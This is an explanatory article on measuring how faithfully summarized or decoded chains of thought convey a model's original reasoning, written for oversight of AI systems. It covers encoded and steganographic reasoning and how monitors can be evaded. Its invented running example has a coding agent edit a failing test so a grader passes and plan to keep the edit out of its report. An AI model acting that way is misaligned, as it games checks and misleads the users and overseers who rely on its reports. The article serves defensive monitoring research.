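# Scoring decoded or summarized model reasoning by the propositions that matter for safety

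## Recovered reasoning and what it is compared with

Recovery fidelity is the degree to which a second-hand account of a language model's reasoning conveys the original reasoning text. The original is the *reference trace*, and the account, which may be a summary, a decoding or a description, is the *recovered trace*. Scoring a recovered trace means comparing it with the reference trace and recording how much of what matters it conveys. In AI oversight, the practice of checking what AI systems do and why, overseers rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act, and many see it only in recovered form. Researchers in text summarization, machine translation and radiology reporting have worked on the same measurement problem for longer, and much of the useful evidence comes from them.

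The reasoning text is usually called a *chain of thought*. At first, people obtained chains of thought by asking a model to think aloud. Developers now train *reasoning models* to reason at length before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard tasks such a model has to write its reasoning out. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of successive computing steps for each token (a word or a piece of a word) it produces, so a longer calculation has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, models often think aloud without needing to. Training also tends to reward the final answer and not the reasoning before it, so the reasoning can contain things that training has removed from the answers.

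Chains of thought are of interest for safety because models that cheat on a task often write so in plain words. Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A monitor, usually another model, can read the chain of thought and flag such passages for review. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which monitors with access to the chain of thought strongly outperformed those without it. Some developers now monitor chains of thought routinely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists universal monitoring of full trajectories, including chains of thought, among the steps the company took to secure internal use.

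OpenAI can do this because it holds the raw text. Its customers do not, and neither do most outside researchers.

### Displayed summaries

Outsiders get a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI states in *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, that it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens and provides a summary only on request. Its models use different summarizers, some "concise" and some "detailed", so two recovered traces from the same provider may differ in fullness because of the summarizer rather than the underlying reasoning. Google calls its thought summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

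Anthropic is the most explicit of the three. According to its documentation page, *Thinking*, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes the reasoning, and on the newer models even the summary stays hidden unless the programmer asks for it. Anthropic used to show more of the reasoning. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model summarized only the long thought processes, about 5% of the total, and users could read the rest in full.

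Anthropic writes that summarization preserves the "key ideas" of the thinking. That is a loose standard, since what counts as key depends on the reader. An agent's passing remark that it will keep quiet about something matters to an overseer, but not to a programmer who only wants to know why a calculation went wrong. The summaries may also be uneven. Anthropic notes that on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more verbose than the rest, so a late decision to conceal something would fall in the more compressed part.

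Published tests of summarizers mostly check whether the summary itself contains harmful material. OpenAI describes one such test in the system card for its o1 model, the safety report that accompanied the release. After training the summarizer to avoid disallowed content, OpenAI ran its standard set of requests that a model should refuse. In 0.06% of cases, the summary contained disallowed content although the answer did not. This test compared the summary with the answer, not with the reasoning it is supposed to convey. For the later o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI reported that the summarizer scored 0.95 on "not_unsafe", a metric for which an automatic grader checks that an output does not violate the company's policy. OpenAI's *deep research system card* describes a second model, a specially prompted o3-mini, that summarizes a research tool's chains of thought. OpenAI ran its standard evaluations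 for disallowed content and safety on this model.

A summarizer could pass all of these tests and still omit every incriminating sentence. Its training might even encourage this, since a summarizer instructed to keep its output clean could learn to soften passages in which a model plans something harmful. The tests cannot show whether this happens in practice. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared displayed summaries with the hidden reasoning in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* and found the reasoning considerably more detailed.

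### Decodings and descriptions of activations

With a summary, readable reasoning exists but someone withholds it. In other cases the reasoning itself is unreadable, and an overseer needs a decoding. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes several ways this could happen and groups them under the term *encoded reasoning*. A model's written reasoning might drift into a private dialect. It might use steganography, where the text reads as ordinary prose but the real content is hidden in small choices, such as which synonym to use. Or it might involve concepts so foreign that familiar words no longer help, much as a layperson can read every word of an advanced proof without understanding it.

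*Latent reasoning* goes further, because the model does part of its work without writing tokens at all. It works in *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a network computes internally, which pass from one round of computation to the next without being turned into words. When Schulz wrote in October 2025, no one had shown that such designs could match the best models, but that has since changed. GPT-6 Astra uses a technique of this kind called recurrent depth, as the trade news site Forkast reported on its release in September 2026, and its traces are markedly less legible than its predecessor's. Some ordinary written reasoning is also getting harder to read. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers the more capable Mythos 5, describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. OpenAI reports no evidence of steganography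 in Astra, so it remains a theoretical possibility for that model.

In a controlled setting, Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, recovered reasoning that a model had written in a simple letter cipher, and could check the result because they knew the plain text. Latent reasoning has no such plain text, so it has to be checked another way. Engels and colleagues studied DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole block of text in repeated passes. Each pass gives the next both a draft in tokens and a set of vectors that no one can read directly. If the vectors are treated as unreadable, the longest stretch of computation between two readable points is up to 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding conventional model. The researchers then replaced the information in the vectors with a few likely tokens at each position.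 Keeping the eight most probable tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, left the model's scores on a set of capability benchmarks unchanged. If those tokens count as readable, the factor falls to 1.1. The experiment is good evidence that the tokens carry what the model needs for its tasks, but it does not produce a text that an overseer could compare with the decoding sentence by sentence.

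The last kind of recovered trace is a description of the model's activations in words, which an overseer might want even when the written reasoning is legible. For example, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. These descriptions, too, normally have no reference trace.

The three kinds differ in whether a scorer has a reference to compare against. A summary has one, though it may exist only on the provider's servers. An experimenter has the reference for an encoded trace if they chose the code, but not if the code is unknown. For latent reasoning and activations, there may never have been a text. Most scoring methods assume that a reference trace is available, and developers or evaluators with privileged access can use them directly. Others will have to test a recovery method on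 cases with a known reference and hope that the result carries over to cases without one.

### Fidelity to the text and faithfulness to the model

The comparison treats the reference trace as ground truth, but the trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The literature often uses "faithfulness" both for how accurately one text represents another and for how accurately a chain of thought reflects the model. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging single chains of thought, defines a chain as faithful if it reflects the internal process that led to the answer. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) uses "factual faithfulness" for the relation between a summary and its source document, and measures it with two automatic scorers, SummaC and AlignScore. Recovery fidelity is also a relation between two texts. Here, unqualified "faithfulness" means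 the relation between a chain of thought and the model.

There is good reason to doubt that chains of thought are always faithful. Schulz cites studies in which considerations missing from the chain of thought determined the answer, and others in which the chain of thought was a rationalization after the fact. Faithfulness seems to depend largely on whether the model needs to reason in writing to reach a result. Schulz reports that current models set out their steps faithfully when they do, but the text deserves much less trust when they could have answered without it. The problem is not shrinking on its own, since OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

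Either property can hold without the other. An agent might tamper with a file for a reason that never appears in its bland reasoning. A summary that conveys this reasoning exactly has perfect recovery fidelity but still misleads its reader. Comparing the summary with the reasoning won't reveal the problem, because the omission is in the reasoning itself. If the summarizer instead guesses the hidden motive from the agent's actions and presents it as something the agent stated, the reader gets closer to the truth, but the recovery has failed.

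A summary should be marked down for presenting a guess that is not in the reference as the agent's reasoning, even if the guess is right. The reader cannot tell the guess from the agent's own words, and the next guess may be wrong. Interpretation is welcome if it is labeled, but a recovered trace is only meant to convey what the reference contains.

Oversight also does not need a complete record of the model's processing. Schulz argues that a monitoring scheme can tolerate irrelevant or even unfaithful passages, provided that the model cannot reason towards a dangerous act without the monitor catching it. When the monitor reads a decoded or summarized version, the dangerous reasoning must both appear in the original text and survive the recovery. Recovery fidelity concerns only whether it survives.

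### Terms of comparison

A text *entails* a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. It *contradicts* the statement if the two cannot both be true. Often neither relation holds, because the text leaves the matter open. The order matters for entailment, since "the agent edited the payment test" entails "the agent edited a test", but not the reverse. A scorer therefore has to decide which text to take as given.

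Two measures handle this in opposite ways. Both start by splitting the texts into *claims*, single statements that can be true or false on their own.

- *Claim precision* is the number of recovered claims that the reference trace supports, divided by the number of all recovered claims. It falls when the recovery contains something wrong or invented.
- *Claim recall* is the number of reference claims that the recovered trace conveys, divided by the number of all reference claims. It falls when something goes missing.

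A text supports or conveys a claim if it entails that claim. For precision, the scorer checks whether the reference entails each recovered claim; for recall, the scorer checks whether the recovered trace entails each reference claim. With thousands of traces, a person will rarely make these decisions. A *model judge*, which is a language model prompted to rate or label texts, can make them instead. It might label each claim "entailed", "contradicted" or "neither", or it might give the whole recovery a single grade for closeness, as the judge of Fang and Marks did. A judge makes errors of its own, so its labels are not a second ground truth.

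### The running example

The following case is invented but not far-fetched, given how openly models have written about cheating. A company has set a software agent to work on its payment system. An automatic grader will run the tests afterwards, and the agent will write a report for its user. The reference trace contains six propositions:

- **P1.** The user asked the agent to make the payment tests pass.
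- **P2.** One test fails because of a rounding bug.
- **P3.** The agent considered fixing the bug.
- **P4.** The agent decided to edit the test instead.
- **P5.** Its reason was that the grader only checks whether tests pass.
- **P6.** "I will not mention the edit in my report."

An overseer reads the trace to reach a *safety verdict*. In this case the verdict is "flag" if and only if the agent edits the test and intends to hide the edit. The rule requires both because editing a test is sometimes legitimate, and a user who is told about the edit can object to it. The reference trace contains both the edit (P4) and the intention to hide it (P6), so the correct verdict is "flag".

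Five recovered traces follow, each scored by the definitions above with every proposition counted as one claim. "Its" in P5 means the agent's throughout.

| Recovered trace | Difference from the reference | Verdict | Claim precision | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | P4 becomes "The user decided to edit the test instead" | Do not flag | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Flipped intent | P6 becomes "I will mention the edit in my report" | Do not flag | 5/6 | 5/6 |
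| Missing step | P6 is absent | Do not flag | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| Harmless omission | P2 is absent | Flag | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| Correct paraphrase | Different wording, same six propositions | Flag | 6/6 | 6/6 |

The wrong actor, the flipped intent and the missing step are *verdict-changing errors*, because each leads a reader who applies the rule to a different verdict than the reference trace warrants. All three are *false clears*, because the recovery hides a reason to flag. The opposite mistake, a *false alarm*, would occur if the agent had written that it would mention the edit and the recovery added a "not".

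The missing step is the least obvious of the three. Without P6, the recovered trace contains no false statement. A suspicious reader might still wonder what the agent meant to put in its report, but the rule requires an intention to hide the edit, and nothing in the remaining text shows one. The altered P4, which names the wrong actor, contradicts the original only if we assume a single decision to edit the test, because the user and the agent could both have decided to edit it. For the score, it is enough that the reference does not support the altered P4.

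The missing step and the harmless omission both get perfect precision and a recall of five sixths, because claim precision and recall, as defined so far, count every proposition equally. But the harmless omission leaves out the cause of a failing test, which makes no difference to the verdict, while the missing step leaves out the only sentence about concealment.

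## Choosing the propositions that decide a safety verdict

To tell whether an omission is harmless, a scorer has to know which propositions the safety verdict depends on. It is best to choose them from the reference trace alone, before anyone reads a recovered trace, because a fluent summary makes whatever it includes look like the main point.

### The alteration test

The work starts with a safety question narrow enough that two careful readers of the same trace would give the same answer. "Is this agent trustworthy?" is too broad. "Is the agent hiding an edit to a test from its user?" will do. The scorer then writes the verdict as a function of a few conditions. For the running example:

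flag = E and H

Here E is the condition that the agent edits the test, and H that it intends to hide the edit. The scorer lists the propositions in the reference trace, deletes or alters them one at a time, and works out the verdict again from the changed text. If the verdict changes, the proposition is *decisive*.

Only P4 and P6 are decisive. Deleting or altering P1, P2, P3 or P5 leaves both conditions in place. For example, E and H hold whether the agent's reason was that the grader only checks whether tests pass or that it was short of time. Deleting P6 removes the only support for H, so the verdict becomes "do not flag". Deleting P4 also changes the verdict, because E no longer follows. P6 still mentions "the edit", but a reader could only guess who made it and which file it changed. With P3 still in the text, "the edit" could just as well be a fix for the rounding bug.

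Finding the propositions that matter requires negating them as well as deleting them. This rule treats missing evidence as "do not flag", so deletion mostly exposes false clears. In the earlier example of a false alarm, deleting "I will mention the edit in my report" leaves the verdict at "do not flag", but adding a "not" to the sentence changes it to "flag".

Each alteration should change only one thing, such as who acts or whether the sentence contains a "not", because free rewriting could turn any sentence into a confession. The test then sorts propositions into decisive and not decisive. Radiologists use finer severity scales for errors in reports, but a scorer needs this two-way distinction before any finer one.

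### When the trace repeats itself

Suppose the agent adds a seventh proposition after P6:

- **P7.** "The user does not need to hear about this."

The trace now contains the concealment twice, in P6 and P7. If the scorer deletes either one, the other still supports H. A scorer that deletes propositions one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters and that P4 is the only decisive proposition. A summary that drops both P6 and P7 would then keep everything on the scorer's list and still be a false clear.

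The remedy is to test sets of propositions. Let *T* be all the propositions in the trace and *v*(*T*) the verdict they support. A set *S* is decisive if removing or altering its members changes *v*(*T*), and it is *minimal* if no smaller part of it would do the same. A proposition is decisive if it belongs to at least one minimal decisive set. With P7 in the trace, the minimal sets are {P4} and {P6, P7}, so three propositions are decisive. Requiring sets to be minimal excludes irrelevant propositions such as P2. Removing P2 and P4 together changes the verdict, but so does removing P4 alone, so {P2, P4} is not minimal.

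A long trace has too many sets of propositions to test them all. Seven propositions form only 127 non-empty sets, but 200 form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. The scorer can instead work from the written rule, listing every statement that supports each condition and noting whether the statements support it separately or only together. P6 and P7 each support H separately, so H fails only if a recovery loses both. In a different case, an agent might write "Section 3 of the report covers the test edit" and, much later, "I will leave out section 3". These sentences reveal the concealment only when read together, so losing either one hides it.

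When the rule joins its conditions with "and", as it does here, a recovery omits the reason to flag if it leaves even one condition unsupported. When the rule joins them with "or", a recovery omits the reason only if it supports none of the conditions that hold in the trace.

Repetition also makes altered propositions harder to score. A recovery that flips P6 but keeps P7 contradicts itself, since it says the agent both will and will not tell the user. The scorer has to decide in advance what verdict a contradictory trace gets. For oversight, "flag" is the safer choice, because it gives the reader a reason to check the original. With that rule, the flipped P6 still counts as an error but doesn't change the verdict.

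### What to record about each proposition

To make one change at a time, the scorer needs to know what a proposition consists of. Nine fields cover most of what a safety verdict can depend on. Each row of the table gives a change to one field in the original six-proposition trace. Showing a change in order requires an extra sentence, so for that row the trace ends with a change of mind: "Actually, I will mention it."

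| Field | Change | Verdict after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "The user decided to edit the test instead" | Do not flag |
| Action | "The agent decided to rerun the test instead" | Do not flag |
| Object | "The agent decided to edit the rounding code instead" | Do not flag |
| Intent | "I forgot to mention the edit in my report" | Do not flag |
| Negation | "I will mention the edit in my report" | Do not flag |
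| Certainty | "I might not mention the edit in my report" | The rule does not settle it |
| Condition | "I will not mention the edit if the user has already approved it" | Do not flag |
| Order | The change of mind moves to before P6 | Flag, where the original warranted "do not flag" |
| Cause | "Its reason was that the test was out of date" | Flag, as before |

The record for P6 would be: actor (the agent), action (mention), object (the edit), intent (deliberate), negation (yes), certainty (definite), condition (none), order (after the decision to edit), and cause (not stated). Filling in "none" and "not stated" is useful because a recovery can add a condition or motive that the agent never gave.

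The row for certainty shows a gap in the rule, which requires an intention to hide the edit but doesn't specify how firm that intention must be. Finding such gaps now is better than finding them when two graders disagree about a summary. The scorer could decide that "might" is enough, because an agent that is considering concealment already warrants further review.

An *invented proposition* can change the verdict without changing any field of a reference proposition. A recovered trace could convey all six propositions correctly and then add, "In the end, the agent told the user about the edit." Claim recall would be perfect and P4 and P6 would be intact, but the reader would still clear the agent. An invented proposition can also cause a false alarm, for example by attributing a plan to hide something to an agent that had none. The scorer can't list every possible invention, but the rule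 again narrows the search. For each condition, the scorer writes down one statement that would establish it and one that would cancel it, then checks the recovered trace for equivalent statements that the reference does not support.

### Two older lists of errors

Researchers in summarization and translation have drawn up similar lists. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) classifies the factual errors in machine-written news summaries. Its examples use a text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019. A summary that says the FDA rejected the vaccine contains a *predicate error*. One that says the FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine contains an *entity error*, a category that also covers swapped roles. Giving the wrong year is a *circumstance error*. A *coreference error*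 is a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing, and a *discourse link error* puts events in the wrong order or links them with the wrong cause. An *out of article error* is information absent from the source, and a *grammatical error* leaves a sentence without a clear meaning.

Checking actors includes checking coreference, because a summary can put the blame on the wrong party without changing any names if it leaves unclear what "it" or "they" refers to.

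The typology has no category for omissions. That is reasonable for news summaries, which have to leave out most of the article, but it means that omitting P6 from a recovered trace does not count as an error. The typology also has no separate category for intent.

Pagnoni and colleagues' annotators also agreed more on whether a sentence contained an error than on what kind of error it was. Three people judged each sentence of 2,250 summaries. Their agreement, measured with kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual but 0.39 on the kind of error, even though the second figure covers only sentences that all three had rejected. A scorer should therefore not base a verdict on the category of an error. It is safer to record which field changed and apply the rule again.

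The categories did help show what the automatic metrics of the time missed. ROUGE-L, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, were best at detecting unverifiable content. Pagnoni and colleagues found that both did poorly on errors in predicates, entities and circumstances, which include naming the wrong actor or action.

Translation researchers have come closer to asking for a safety verdict. In 2021, the yearly machine translation conference WMT ran a task in which systems had to decide whether a translated sentence contained a *critical error*. Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, define this as a misleading deviation in meaning that may have health, safety, legal, reputational, religious or financial implications. They list five categories:

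- **TOX**: hate, violence or profanity.
- **SAF**: health or safety risks.
- **NAM**: names of people, organizations or places.
- **SEN**: negation or the polarity of a sentiment.
- **NUM**: numbers, dates, times or units.

A system can mistranslate each kind of content, introduce it without basis in the source, or delete it. The scheme records what an error concerns separately from how it arises, and it has a category for omissions, which FRANK lacks. The annotators, who were professional translators, marked the blank space where a missing name should have been. The SEN category also covers certainty, since changing "possibly" to "with certainty" counts as a critical error.

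| Part of the proposition | Closest FRANK category | Closest WMT 2021 category |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, object | Entity, coreference | NAM, but only for names |
| Action | Predicate | None |
| Intent | None | None |
| Negation | Predicate | SEN |
| Certainty | Circumstance | SEN |
| Condition | Circumstance | None |
| Order, cause | Discourse link | None |
| Invented proposition | Out of article | Introduced content, in any of the five |
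| Missing proposition | None | Deleted content, in any of the five |

Neither list is enough for reasoning traces. The flipped intent in the running example is a clear SEN error, but replacing "the agent" with "the user" fits none of the five WMT categories well, because neither phrase is a name. Specia and colleagues told their translators to ignore critical errors outside the five, so the translators could have left a wrong actor like this unmarked.

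### How well models detect critical errors

Instead of listing propositions, a scorer could ask a model judge whether a recovery contains a critical error. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, gave models an English sentence with its German translation and asked for a single label, error or no error. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. Models that received only a short instruction scored between 0.16 and 0.34 on the WMT 2021 data. Better prompts and a majority vote over three answers brought GPT-4o to 0.42, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.51 after further training on the task. The best system in the original competition scored 0.546 on English to German, though on a different set of test sentences.

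GPT-4o scored 0.95 with the short instruction alone on a second set of sentences, which contained planted errors. The same researchers describe how they built this set in *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2025). They took short English sentences from the Stack Exchange forums and British government guidance, translated them with DeepL, and had GPT-4o insert one controlled error without changing the rest of the sentence. The test portion contains 500 correct translations and 100 errors in each of five categories. Models rechecked every example three times before a person verified it.

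This procedure explains much of the gap. A single planted error is easy to spot in an otherwise clean translation, and repeated checking removes doubtful cases. Real mistranslations appear among other flaws, and people often disagree about which mistranslations are critical. The low scores on the 2021 data may therefore partly reflect uncertain labels rather than poor detection. Scores on the 2022 edition of the task are higher, at 0.92 for the trained GPT-4o-mini, but WMT warns on the task's page that the domain and annotations differ from those of 2021.

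The tested models are old, and current ones would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that Chopra and colleagues report no results by category, so readers can't tell whether the models missed negations more often than numbers. A scorer who asks a judge only for "error" or "no error" has the same problem. If the judge answers separately for each decisive proposition, the scorer can at least see where it makes mistakes.

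Prompt wording also affects error detection. The tuned prompts told models to choose "no error" when uncertain. With its tuned prompt, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.55 to 0.17 on F1 for the error class, a score that combines how many errors a detector finds with how often the errors it flags are real. The instruction cannot fully explain the drop, because GPT-4o improved with a similar one. Still, "no error" is a poor default for a judge of recovered reasoning, because every doubtful case would count as a correct recovery.

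### How the question changes the decisive set

P4 and P6 are decisive only for the question about a hidden edit. Other reasonable questions about the same trace have other decisive sets.

| Safety question | Decisive propositions |
|---|---|
| Is the agent hiding an edit to the test? | P4, P6 |
| Did the agent decide to edit a test at all? | P4 |
| Did the agent edit the test to exploit the grader? | P4, P5 |
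| Is the agent leaving a known bug in the payment system? | P2, P4 |

For the last question, the "harmless omission" of P2 produces a false clear. Evaluators should therefore always report a fidelity score with the question used to compute it.

The same trace can have different correct verdicts, depending on what a monitor is asked to look for. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained *OwlSight*, a monitor for chains of thought, to read a trace together with a *Factor*, a written description of what to look for and what counts as finding it. The monitor then judges the Factor "Applied" or "Not Applied". In one example trace, a model solves a problem in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. The correct verdict is "Applied" if the Factor is the use of Euler's method for reducing exponents, and "Not Applied" if it is the use of a binomial expansion.

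Under their definition, a Factor applies only when the target shapes the model's reasoning or behavior, not when the model merely mentions it. Suppose an agent writes, "I could edit the test, but that would be cheating, so I will fix the bug." A summary that recovers the idea of editing the test but omits the rejection creates a false alarm, so the rejection is decisive. A summary that presents a decision to cheat as a passing thought makes the opposite error, a false clear.

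Yan and colleagues also compared narrow questions (fine-grained Factors), such as whether an appeal to authority moved the model towards answer B, with broad ones (coarse-grained Factors), such as whether the model gives in to outside pressure. They scored monitors by multiplying the share of positive cases detected by the share of negative cases correctly cleared, so a monitor that always gives the same answer gets zero. Averaged over eleven categories and expressed out of 100, OwlSight scored 69.6 on the narrow questions and 66.8 on the broad ones. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash, fell from 68.3 to 55.1. Narrow questions seem better for an ordinary model judge, although not in every category. On reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the grader), the category closest to the running example, OwlSight did better with the broad question (40.9 against 18.0), while Qwen3.8-Flash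 dropped from 40.6 with the narrow question to 2.8 with the broad one. It is worth testing a question's wording on traces with known answers before relying on it.

### Which propositions to check first

There is now good evidence that summarizers distort some parts of a trace far more than others, and sensitive content most of all. The order in which we check for recovery errors therefore matters.

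In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large research study. The documents in a pair share a template but make different claims. One might conclude that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The researchers asked 22 language model versions for a one-sentence summary of each document. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a clearly separate note of disagreement. A model judge labeled the summaries. On a sample of 100, its judgments of whether a summary was faithful all matched the majority judgment of five human annotators.

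Every model was less faithful when it had reason to reject the claim, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The difference averaged 30.7 points for claims involving safety or social bias and 16.8 for false statements in mathematics and general knowledge, but was close to zero for contested questions of politics, history or science. The models could therefore summarize such documents well, and the distortion depended on what the document claimed.

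The most troubling distortion is *silent inversion*, in which the summary reports the opposite of the source without any sign of a change. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, did this in 46.9% of cases involving safety-related claims it had reason to reject. The rate was 6.2% before developers trained it on examples of preferred and rejected answers. Other models fail more visibly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of these documents and silently inverted 1.3%. Refusals are inconvenient for an overseer, but silent inversion is worse because it gives a false all-clear.

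Obvious remedies helped only partly. Explicitly telling models to report only what the document states raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models, but lowered it for some. Asking Llama-3.1 70B to reason before summarizing widened its gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

The study did not use reasoning traces, and Zahraei and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to the work of agents. The effect may be weaker there, because the distortion seems to require a firm belief that the source is wrong, and a summarizer has no prior belief about whether an agent will mention an edit. But safety training contributes to the distortion. When the researchers removed safety data from a model's training, its faithfulness on safety-related claims rose by 7.5 points after the preference stage. This supports the earlier worry that a summarizer's training could lead it to soften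 harmful plans, although no one has measured how often this happens.

It therefore makes sense to start with the decisive propositions that conflict with a model's safety training, and to check their negation first. In the running example that means P6, where changing one "not" would produce a reassuring promise. The next thing to check is certainty. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, silent inversion almost disappeared, with two cases in 4,592 responses. The models mostly weakened the claims instead, for example by changing "confirmed" to "alleges". In a recovered trace, the same weakening could turn "I will not mention the edit" into "the agent considers not mentioning the edit".

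Scorers should also check early whether a summary preserves the agent's factual mistakes, because the models in the study often corrected false statements without saying so. Suppose an agent deletes a database, mistakenly believing it is a test copy. A summary that replaces this belief with the truth would make the accident look like deliberate destruction of live data.

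## Scoring by overall similarity

Before anyone can check decisive propositions one at a time, someone has to do the work of choosing them. An *overall similarity score* avoids this work by comparing the two texts as wholes and giving one number for how alike they are. A scorer can get the number by counting shared words, comparing numerical representations of the texts, or asking a language model for a rating.

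### Counting shared words

The best-known word-overlap score is BLEU, which machine translation researchers have used since Papineni, Roukos and colleagues' *Bleu* (2002). It compares a translation, or here a recovered trace, with a reference in three steps:

1. For runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words, find the share of the recovered trace's runs that also occur in the reference. This gives four precisions, *p*₁ to *p*₄. A repeated run counts at most as often as it appears in the reference.
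2. Take the geometric mean of the four, (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).
3. If the recovered trace has *c* words and the reference has more, *r*, multiply by a brevity penalty, e^(1 − *r*/*c*). Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words it was sure of.

Papineni (2002) explains that single-word matches in BLEU account for adequacy and longer matches for fluency. BLEU pools its counts over many sentences because it was designed to compare translation systems.

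ROUGE, a family of scores for evaluating summaries, emphasizes recall, the share of the reference's words or runs of consecutive words that the summary contains. Many implementations combine precision and recall into F1, which for single words is 2*m*/(*c* + *r*), where *m* is the number of matching words and *c* and *r* are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference. ROUGE-L replaces *m* with the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

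P6 in the running example, "I will not mention the edit in my report", has nine words. Dropping "not" reverses its meaning but leaves eight words, all of which match, so the F1 is 2 × 8/(8 + 9) = 16/17, or 0.94. The correct paraphrase "My summary leaves the change out" has six words and shares only "my" and "the" with P6, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(6 + 9) = 4/15, or 0.27. ROUGE-L also gives the reversal 0.94 but gives the paraphrase only 0.13, because "my" and "the" appear in the opposite order. With BLEU, the reversal has precisions of 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 3/5 and a brevity penalty of 0.88, for a score of 0.68. The paraphrase scores zero because it shares no two consecutive words with P6.

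The scores are just as misleading for the whole 53-word trace. The table gives the single-word F1 for the earlier recovered traces, except that the trace in the last row rewords only P6 and copies the rest.

| Recovered trace | Word-overlap F1 | Correct verdict preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped intent ("not" dropped from P6) | 104/105 = 0.99 | No |
| Wrong actor in P4 | 52/53 = 0.98 | No |
| Harmless omission of P2 | 90/98 = 0.92 | Yes |
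| Missing step (P6 absent) | 88/97 = 0.91 | No |
| Correct paraphrase of P6 | 92/103 = 0.89 | Yes |

No cutoff can separate the good recoveries from the bad ones here. Every word counts about equally, and the word that decides the verdict is a small share of the text. That share shrinks as the trace gets longer, so deleting one word from a 1,000-word trace still leaves an F1 of 0.9995. But a faithful paraphrase loses points for every word it changes, even if the word is unimportant.

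This pattern is common in English because people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two and restate it by replacing most of its words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the effect on a small set of instructions and hypotheses. Overlap was the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful full rewrites about 0.06.

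### BERTScore and the lessons from translation

Embeddings seemed to offer a way to compare texts without requiring the same wording. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a piece of text. The usual measure for comparing two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, applied this to individual tokens. A language model such as BERT first turns every token in both texts into a vector that reflects its context. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the cosine similarity between token *i* of the recovered trace and token *j* of the reference, the score follows from two averages:

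- Precision is the average, over the *m* tokens of the recovered trace, of each token's best match in the reference: *P* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*(*i*, *j*).
- Recall is the average, over the *n* tokens of the reference, of each token's best match in the recovered trace: *R* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *s*(*i*, *j*).
- F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

"Summary" can now get credit for matching "report", but averaging causes the same problem as before. Suppose the best match for "not" in P6 scores only 0.6 in the reversed sentence, and every other word has a perfect match. Recall is then 8.6/9, precision is 1, and the F1 is 0.98. Real values would differ somewhat, since removing "not" changes the context of the other words, but one poor match among many good ones cannot lower an average by much. Opposites are also a problem, because words such as "great" and "terrible" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors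 tend to be close together.

*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021) tested whether similarity scores drop more for an error that reverses the writer's sentiment than for a harmless one. The study used four edited versions of each of 100 restaurant reviews. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", the harmless edit changed "us" to "him", and the critical edit changed "horrible" to "nice". The third version had both edits, and the fourth was nonsense. Average scores for the harmless and critical edits differed by at most three points out of 100 on all three metrics, while the nonsense scored far lower. Changing "us" to "him" is harmless only if the question is about sentiment, since in a reasoning trace the same change could misidentify the actor.

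METEOR, the third metric, also matches word stems and synonyms, and newer versions give less weight to function words such as "the" and "not". Saadany and Orăsan found that a machine translation that turned "may God not forgive you" into "may God forgive you" still scored 0.91, while the correct version scored 0.99. Weighting words by their general importance can therefore make a metric less sensitive to such errors, because a word that adds little to most sentences may reverse the meaning of a particular one.

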